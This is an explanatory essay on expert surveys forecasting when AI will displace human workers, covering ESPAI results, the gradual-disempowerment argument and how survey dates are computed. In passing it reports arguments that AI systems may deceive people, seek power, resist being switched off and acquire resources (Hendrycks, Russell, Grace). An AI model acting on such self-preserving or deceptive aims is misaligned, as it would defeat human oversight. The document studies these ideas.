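# Expert surveys on when AI will displace people, and how experts weigh the risk today

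## The displacement argument and the four questions experts can be asked about it

Expert surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who build or study it when machines will reach some stated level of ability, and how good or bad the outcome would be. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) as the largest and longest-running of these surveys. AI Impacts, a research project, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey.

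Popular accounts tend to summarize the answers by saying that many AI experts accept that machines which do every task better and more cheaply would displace people, but think this is a long way off. That may be roughly right, but it needs testing, and "a long way off" is vague. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 ESPAI, researchers gave one milestone an even chance by 2042 and another, which sounds almost identical, an even chance by 2098. Counting from 2026, "a long way off" could mean 16 years or 72.

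"Displace" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people lose paid work, or that they lose influence over how firms and governments behave. Giving people who lose their jobs enough to live on would mostly settle the worry about income, whichever jobs go. But someone worried about influence may want to keep particular jobs in human hands, such as those in politics or infrastructure, as the blogger jesswhittles suggests in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*.

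### How the argument runs

Suppose two plumbing-parts wholesalers in the same town each spend £250,000 a year on a six-person accounts office. One buys software for £30,000 that matches invoices, chases late payers and prepares the tax return with fewer mistakes, and it puts part of the saving into lower prices. The owner of the other firm may like his accounts staff and may think the town is better off with them in work, but his customers compare prices. He either buys the software too or loses orders until he closes, and the six jobs in his accounts office disappear in both cases.

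Twelve bookkeepers are now looking for work in a town where a software vendor has made every employer the same offer. No employer has a reason to pay a bookkeeper much more than the software costs for the same output, so the software's price caps their wages, and threatening to strike no longer gives them leverage. In earlier rounds of automation, displaced workers moved into work that machines could not do. In the displacement argument, machines are good enough to do that work too.

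The effect then reaches public institutions. The treasury used to tax the twelve bookkeepers' income, and now it taxes the profits of the wholesalers and the vendor. Its revenue no longer depends on whether the bookkeepers are healthy, educated or content.

According to the competitive-displacement argument, once machines do a task better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to use them instead of people, who lose income and then influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in full, starting from the idea that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People spend what they earn, and their spending steers what firms produce. If machines do the work and there is no large-scale redistribution,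 money stops flowing mainly to workers, and production stops following what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures besides price. A firm can copy software for the cost of the computing, while a person takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions that largely don't apply to software. Once young people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. States face similar pressure from rival states. A government with automated police and soldiers also need not worry that they will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' taxes.

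In their simplified model, wages rise while machines do only part of the work, then collapse before machines do all of it. The curve is an illustration and can't be used to predict dates. But if its shape is right, healthy wages in the early years are not evidence against the argument, so today's wages can't settle the matter.

The displacement argument covers two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off through share ownership or state payments but lose influence over economic decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An expert could easily expect relative disempowerment but dismiss the absolute kind.

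Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the same point but reaches a darker conclusion. In his hypothetical story, managers at first check an AI system's output carefully. After months without a correction they drop the checks, and later they hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose out. Hendrycks adds that competition also selects among the AI systems themselves, favouring those that deceive people and seek power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if every piece of software does exactly what its owner tells it to, so an expert who trusts AI systems to stay obedient has answered Hendrycks but not them.

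### The step critics reject

The last premise, that people who lose their work will also lose their influence, is the one most readily disputed, though nobody seems to have counted the objections. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends it in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), which treats mass unemployment and human extinction as largely one issue. She concedes that if people were excluded only from jobs, the result would be a huge upheaval and probably nothing worse. But she argues that machines that make people unemployable will also beat them at investing, persuasion and political manoeuvre, and that if those machines have aims of their own, those aims will prevail over people's.

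Readers disputed this in the comments under Grace's post. One pointed out that even if a single person controlled all the AI doing all the jobs, that person and his family would still have food and consumer goods. This works as a reply about extinction, provided the owner keeps control, which another reader doubted. It doesn't address what would happen to everybody else, who would have no wages and no leverage over the owner.

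A more hopeful critic might propose that the state tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the problem to the government, which would gain leverage over its citizens by paying their income just as it stopped needing their taxes. The comparison with rentier states gives this reply some support, though more for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since a government can ignore its citizens' opinions and still feed and house them.

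Other critics dispute an earlier step in the argument, the claim that people will lose their work. A comment on the forum post *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI* appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour, software can process 100 invoices or draft 50 letters, while a bookkeeper can process 10 invoices or draft 8 letters. In the time it takes to draft one letter, the software could process two invoices, but the bookkeeper could process only one and a quarter. If software time is scarce, the firm does best to leave letters to her, so she still has work. But if the firm can run another copy of the software for £1 an hour, her eight letters are worth only 16p. The objection therefore rebuts the claim that people will have no work at all, but it doesn't show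 that they will earn a living. The main question is then how scarce machine time will remain.

The displacement argument also assumes that AI keeps improving as people are displaced. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, like similar accounts, combines uninterrupted technological progress with the gradual disempowerment of people. It is unclear who would pay for the next generation of data centres while customers were losing their incomes.

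### What the survey questions refer to

In surveys, experts estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. A person's timeline is the set of probabilities he or she gives for a milestone being reached by different dates.

ESPAI's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents are asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is defined in terms of tasks and FAOL in terms of occupations, and the dates people give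 for them are decades apart.

HLMI is a very high bar, and even specialists understate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a lower bar because it covers most professions rather than all tasks, and requires machines only to match a typical person rather than beat every worker on both quality and price.

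Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something even less demanding, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary from survey to survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll by the news site Cybernews, which took AGI to mean a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Such a system would not have to be capable of physical work, such as fitting a boiler, and it could cost more than the people it matches.

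ESPAI's HLMI question also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Feasibility is whether a machine could do the work, and adoption is whether anyone uses it for that work. The accounts software becomes feasible when somebody could build it, and the wholesaler adopts it when he signs the contract, perhaps years later. This matters for the popular description because the competitive-displacement argument depends on adoption at every step, while the HLMI date is about feasibility. A researcher who answers "2042" has therefore not said that people will lose their work in 2042.

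Current evidence is divided in the same way, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures feasibility. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks of a kind that language models can attempt. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the paper projects 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". This progress is fast, but the standard is well below that of HLMI, which requires machines to do both physical and text-based work better and more cheaply than people.

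AI companies are the furthest along in adoption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code it was merging in November 2026. It also cites a figure for OpenAI's research organisation of 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. Machines now carry out much of the work at these companies, as the argument predicts for firms in a race. Neither figure measures how many people lost a job.

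### Four judgments in one phrase

Someone who "accepts the logic but thinks it distant" seems to have answered four questions: whether machines that could displace people are possible, what would follow if they existed, when they will exist, and how much effort the matter deserves now. Two imagined experts show that an answer to one question only loosely constrains the answers to the others.

| Question | A roboticist | An economist |
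|---|---|---|
| Are such machines possible? | Yes | Yes |
| What would follow? | People lose work, then influence | People lose much paid work; voters tax the owners and stay in charge |
| When? | About 2090 | About 2035 |
| How much effort now? | A great deal, since rebuilding tax systems and constitutions takes generations | Little beyond ordinary retraining schemes |

The roboticist fits the popular description perfectly, but she is the one asking for action. The economist expects the machines within a decade and is relaxed about them. Neither expert's other answers determine their answer to the last question. The roboticist could decide that nobody can usefully plan for 2090 without changing any of her other answers. The only constraint is that someone who thinks the machines are impossible can't give a date for them, though he can still say what would follow if he were wrong.

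ESPAI asks most of these questions separately. It asks for dates, and in another question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how good or bad the long-run result would be. It also asks how valuable it is to work today on the problem of advanced AI systems pursuing badly specified goals. That problem is related to the displacement argument but different from it, so answers about it should not be treated as answers about the argument.

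Real experts also separate the questions. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, by the researcher Carlini, lists mass job loss among his worries and says he thinks it would take "quite a bit better models" than those available when he wrote. He measures the distance in capability and names no year, so people who expect fast progress could agree with him, even though he sounds like the expert of the popular description. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, recalling that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries". He now thinks it might take only a few years. An argument about what such machines would do need not change when the expected date does.

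Some writers doubt that AI's near-term and long-term effects can be separated as neatly as the popular description assumes. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* describes it as odd to expect machines to outcompete low-skilled workers within a few decades and higher-skilled ones only decades later, since that assumes the same things are hard for machines as for people. If the post is right, experts cannot safely assume that job loss will come soon and all larger effects later.

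*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. An expected date for displacement does not resolve this dilemma on its own, because how much to do now also depends on how long the remedies take and how bad the outcome would be.

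Interviews on a related subject, AI systems that improve AI, give the clearest case of experts agreeing on one question and disagreeing on another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that this recursive improvement was possible, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

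## Whether experts accept the argument

No large survey appears to have presented the competitive-displacement argument to AI experts and asked whether they agree with it. The claim that most of them accept its logic is therefore based on their answers to questions about related arguments.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) came closest to asking whether experts accept the argument. AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, including one in which near-full automation of labor leaves most people "economically powerless". The ratings don't measure agreement with the argument. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which. For example,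 a researcher who gives mass powerlessness a 3% chance could still choose "substantial concern".

There are also signs that some researchers reject the argument outright. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers could write in what they saw as the most important misunderstandings behind people's worries about AI. Of the 74 who did, seven named the expectation that humans will become obsolete, and thirteen complained that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the present rate of progress. These numbers are very small, and the question invited only criticism of people's worries.

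In 2023, many AI researchers still attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues found that 55% of 671 respondents did so "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question did not specify which people or which concerns, so a respondent could have had killer robots from films in mind. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim that AI researchers broadly endorse the public's fears.

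### Russell's argument about badly specified goals

The best evidence on how researchers judge an argument for AI risk concerns a different argument from the one discussed here. Since 2016, AI Impacts has shown ESPAI respondents a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell worries about machines that are very good at making decisions, rather than machines that become conscious. He argues that the goal people give such a machine may not match human values, which are hard to define. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it with its task.

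Russell adds a point from mathematics. If a system's goal depends on only some of the variables its choices affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, even if people care about them.

Suppose the owner of the plumbing-parts wholesaler now tells its accounts software to minimise overdue invoices. The software's choices affect the number of overdue invoices, the amount of credit customers get, and the number of customers who stay. The goal covers only the first, so here *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. The software stops giving credit to anybody. The result is what Russell describes as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want": overdue invoices fall to zero, and half the customers leave.

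Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how hard that problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today, with the last two both compared with other problems in AI. The shares below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and AI Impacts' published 2023 results. Each question received about 1,300 answers in 2023.

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
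|---|---|---|---|
| Important? | Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| | Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| | Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| | Very important | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| How hard? | Much easier | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard as other problems | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 26% | 21% |
| Value of work today? | Much less valuable | 10% | 8% |
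| | Less valuable | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable as other problems | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 8% | 9% |

AI Impacts reports that two thirds of respondents in 2016 called the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. By 2023 those shares had risen to 86% and 70%. But between 2022 and 2023, the share who ranked the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%.

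The table gives only weak support to the popular description of the expert who agrees with the argument but isn't in a hurry. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem at least very important, while only 31% thought work on it was more valuable today than work on other problems, but the two scales measure different things. A cancer researcher can think her tumour type very important and also think that work on other tumours is just as valuable. And 70% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, so rating the work "as valuable as other problems" hardly means wanting to leave it for later.

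A better test is to count the people who called the problem important but thought work on it less valuable today. The published totals give only a range for that group's size. In 2023, 86% called the problem at least moderately important and 30% thought work on it less valuable. If the same people answered both questions, as the response totals of 1,322 and 1,321 suggest, between 16% (86 + 30 − 100) and 30% gave both answers. The same calculation gives 22% to 40% for 2022 and at least a third for 2016.

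In 2023, then, under a third of the researchers fit the popular description, at least as regards Russell's problem. The group has probably shrunk since 2016, because its largest possible share in 2023 is slightly below its smallest possible share in 2016, though this comparison is rough because the 2016 figures are rounded. The answers don't show why anyone in the group would put the work off. Some may think the danger is distant, and others may think nobody can make progress until the systems in question exist. Since 57% rated the problem harder than others in AI, the lack of a good way to start on it could be as common a reason as the belief that the danger is distant.

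A researcher can agree with Russell without accepting the displacement argument, which does not depend on machines pursuing the wrong goal. They could consider Russell's problem among the most important in the field and expect people to keep their jobs and votes once somebody solves it. Another researcher could dismiss Russell's problem and still expect obedient machines to put everybody out of work.

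### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asks about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does AI research makes AI improve faster and faster. Whether this happens affects how long people would have to adapt after machines match them and before machines far surpass them.

In one version of the question, respondents rate how likely a short argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, including progress in AI itself. This feedback loop, it continues, could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts gives the answers for 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 299 people answered.

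| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

In 2023, 29% of researchers thought the argument likely to be right, the same share as in 2016. Another 24% gave it about an even chance. Because that group can be counted with either side, the results could support two accurate but opposite headlines, that 53% gave the argument at least about an even chance and that 71% gave it about an even chance or less.

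Over the same seven years, ESPAI's date for an even chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047. Researchers as a group barely changed their minds about what HLMI would set off, so their forecast date can evidently shift without much change in their view of the argument.

Other respondents answered versions of the question that assumed HLMI will exist at some point. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

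The forecast about professions is the more useful one here. If machines become vastly cheaper than people in every profession, comparative advantage may keep the bookkeeper in work, but her work won't pay enough to live on. The median researcher thinks machines vastly cheaper or more capable than people in every profession are more likely than not within a generation of HLMI. But ESPAI's question covered only what the machines could do, so respondents did not forecast who would be hired.

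### When a distant date passes for disagreement

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll in *MIT Technology Review* titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had written to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), senior researchers whom the association has honoured, and 80 replied. Etzioni used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

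Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had mistaken a distant date for a lack of concern. They were right about the poll, because Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence but made a claim about danger in his headline.

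Etzioni's answer options make the problem worse. "More than 25 years" from 2016 starts in 2041, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Researchers in the 2024 ESPAI gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. Even that date, much earlier than in past forecasts, would fall just inside the "more than 25 years" option.

A quarter of the fellows in the poll said superintelligence would never arrive, and they are the only respondents in these surveys who plainly rejected the possibility. The other three quarters accepted it. This split is useful to know because ESPAI's date questions obscure it. However, superintelligence under Bostrom's definition need not be cheap, and even a brilliant machine would displace very few people if it cost £10,000 an hour.

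Experts who accept the argument may also disagree with a survey statement because of the date it gives. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists, who work on software for human language. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe "this century" at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Anyone who expected the catastrophe in 2130 had to disagree, however convincing they found the argument.

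### Whether experts know the arguments

Experts can accept an argument only if they have encountered it. In 2025, Severin Field, who later led the interview study on automating AI research, surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked which AI safety concepts they knew and how far they agreed with common objections to the field.

Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. This is the second of the two main premises in Russell's argument. The experts may well have known the idea under another name, but it's hard to say that people accept the logic of a literature when they don't know its basic terms.

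Field found that respondents fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

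### What researchers say at length

Interviews let people explain their views but reach fewer people than surveys do. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automating AI research, and 25 accepted. The team found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two leading AI conferences. The other ten came through the team's professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees, whom the team had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

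This way of choosing people largely explains why the interviewees agreed that AI could improve itself. People who have published on self-improving AI, or whom colleagues recommended as having thought deeply about it, are unlikely to think the subject is nonsense. Even so, two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

Seven interviewees worked at the leading AI companies and nine at universities. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods, while the university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

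Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen old objections fail one after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss runaway progress. One PhD student said that people who raise the subject at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Some company researchers conceded that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce the same divide even if nobody changed their mind.

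The interviews contain a little direct evidence on displacement. A professor predicted that once AI can run whole research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try everything they can to remove the humans. This prediction applies the competitive step of the displacement argument to the researchers' own jobs. By contrast, a company researcher thought that AI companies know too little about other industries to automate them alone, and would do better to trade with them and make their people more productive.

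Interviewees worried about the loss of human relevance or employment in six of the 25 conversations, as often as they worried about the concentration of power. Far more worried that self-improving AI would amplify every other risk (18 conversations) or that society would fail to keep up (17). More than six may have been worried about relevance or employment, because an interviewee who spent the hour on cyberattacks may have had views on unemployment that he didn't mention. One person devised the categories and applied them to the transcripts, so a second reader might have counted differently.

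### The steps experts have judged

The evidence that "most experts accept the logic" is strongest if the claim is about what is possible. Three quarters of the fellows Etzioni surveyed gave some date for superintelligence, even if a remote one. Nearly all of the 25 interviewees thought AI could come to improve itself, though much of that agreement is due to how the team found them. ESPAI adds little on this point because respondents answer its conditional questions on the assumption that HLMI will exist.

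Almost no survey evidence supports the claim that competition would force firms and states to replace people. The professor's remark about bottlenecks is an opinion about one industry, and the company researcher disagreed with at least part of it. AI researchers also have no special expertise on this question. An economist or a wholesaler is better placed to judge whether the wholesaler can afford to keep his accounts staff, because that depends on prices and customers.

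Russell's question is relevant to only one version of the argument's last step, from lost work to lost influence. In response, 86% of researchers called badly specified goals at least a moderately important problem, which lends some support to Katja Grace's view that machines with aims of their own could prevail over people. The question did not cover Kulveit and colleagues' case, in which people can lose influence even if the machines stay obedient.

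Support for a policy doesn't show that experts accept the argument. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this because she fears engineered viruses, without ever having thought about wages.

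A survey could easily test this directly. It could ask respondents to suppose that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then ask for three probabilities: that firms that kept their human staff would fail, that most people would be unable to earn a living, and that most people would lose their say in how their country is run. ESPAI already asks about the intelligence explosion in this way, telling respondents to "assume that HLMI will exist". Until a survey asks these questions, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that many AI researchers think very capable machines are possible and consider giving them the wrong goals a serious problem.

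## How a survey turns opinions into a date

The year 2042, which press reports give as AI researchers' date for HLMI, is calculated from ESPAI responses. AI Impacts collects three answers from each respondent, fits a curve to them, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average crosses 50%. Each step involves a choice, and a few of these choices move the date by decades.

### Three answers from each person

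In 2023, AI Impacts received 1,714 answers to the HLMI question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).

A consistent person would express the same beliefs in either format. If she thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, she writes "20" beside 50% on one form and "50%" beside 20 years on the other. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and tabulated the answers before any processing. Those answers show a large framing effect, meaning the format alone changed what people said.

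| Fixed probabilities: when will HLMI be this likely? | Median answer | Fixed years: how likely is HLMI by then? | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | In 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | In 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | In 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who had to name years typically put a 50% chance 20 years away. Those who had to name probabilities typically gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap.

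Grace and colleagues found much the same after fitting and averaging the curves. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance 17 years after 2023 in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years after in the fixed-years framing, which gives 2040 and 2057. The published date, 2047, combines the two. If AI Impacts had given everyone the fixed-probabilities questions, the published date would have been 2040.

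The gap also appears in other years, surveys and questions. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years framing also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter. When ESPAI respondents forecast the automation of retail sales jobs, the median answer in the fixed-years framing was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

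It isn't clear why this happens, but people may take hints from the question format. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that range is sensible and spread her probabilities across it, while someone who has to fill in a year for 90% must treat the event as nearly certain by some date. Neither format is obviously neutral, so there is no correct date for better arithmetic to recover.

AI Impacts has also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the field has come a third of the way, the remaining two thirds would take another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct HLMI question. This method covers only one area of AI at a time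 and assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

### From three points to a curve

Suppose one respondent gives exactly the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, 5, 20 and 50 years. To combine her view with other people's, AI Impacts needs to know how likely she thinks HLMI is after 12 years or 35, which nobody asked her. It fills the gaps with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for the time until something happens. The formula is

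f(t) = t^(a−1) · e^(−t/b) / (b^a · Γ(a))

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The probability of HLMI within t years, F(t), is the area under f from 0 to t.

The two parameters are the shape, a, and the scale, b. Doubling b doubles the number of years it takes to reach any given probability of HLMI. If a is 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived. If a is larger, an early arrival is less likely and the probability is concentrated around a middle date.

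A computer then looks for the a and b that bring the curve closest to her three answers. It squares the gap between her probability and the curve's at each point, and chooses the a and b that make the sum of the three squares smallest. A shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years fit her answers well. The resulting curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, where she had said 90%.

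The fit is worse for other respondents, because a curve with two parameters can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%, which reduced the chance of the event taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

Part of the problem is that squared gaps count an error of five percentage points equally anywhere on the curve. Moving from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind, but moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski recommends "log loss", a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He estimates that squared gaps produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined.

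Zhang and colleagues also point out that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent somebody who thinks HLMI may never arrive. A quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll said "never" about superintelligence, and presumably some ESPAI respondents think the same about HLMI. A respondent with that view who got the fixed-probabilities form would still have to write a number of years beside 90%. This may be why the mean answer in that box was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50.

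### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts next calculates the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. These means form the aggregate forecast, a single probability curve that combines both framings.

For example, in a panel of three, Ana might think HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 5 years, Ben within 20 and Carla within 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can use a gamma curve with shape 1, or exponential curve, for all three. Each person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is that person's median (5, 20 or 100).

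| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% |
| 18 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 82% | 29% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |
| 175 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

The average crosses 50% after about 18 years, so a report in the style of ESPAI would give 18 years as the panel's forecast for HLMI. The median of the three medians is 20 years, and their mean is about 42. All three figures are valid summaries of the same opinions, and a newspaper could print any of them as the panel's forecast.

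The averaged curve is also much wider than Ben's. It reaches 10% in just under 2 years and 90% only after 175 years, while Ben's reaches 10% in year 3 and 90% in year 66. The average is wider because it includes the disagreement among Ana, Ben and Carla as well as each person's own uncertainty. Its early part comes mostly from Ana and its late part almost entirely from Carla.

ESPAI's real curve is lopsided in the same way. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. The 2047 date alone therefore leaves out the 10% chance that HLMI arrives within four years of the survey and the 20% chance that it has not arrived by 2110.

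A minority of respondents probably accounts for much of the early probability. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, but the mean was 18% because about 15% of respondents gave it 50% or more. "Researchers see a 10% chance by 2027" fairly describes the average, but many of them put the chance much lower.

Averaging probabilities instead of dates limits the effect of extreme answers. If Carla changes her median from 100 years to 1,000, the average curve crosses 50% after 22 years instead of 18, while the mean of the three medians rises from 42 years to 342. Many ESPAI respondents also gave very distant dates. The mean answer across the survey for an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20, so averaging the dates would have produced a forecast in the fourth millennium.

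The narrow band around the average in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the sample estimates that average. It is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues warn that the band narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, and that the forecasts had not moved closer together.

Even specialists describe the result loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2047 as researchers' "median estimate" for a 50% probability of HLMI, but 2047 is the year when a mean curve passes 50%. The median answers in the two framings were 20 and 40 years, which would be 2043 and 2063.

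### The date in each wave

The four waves of ESPAI have produced four HLMI dates.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

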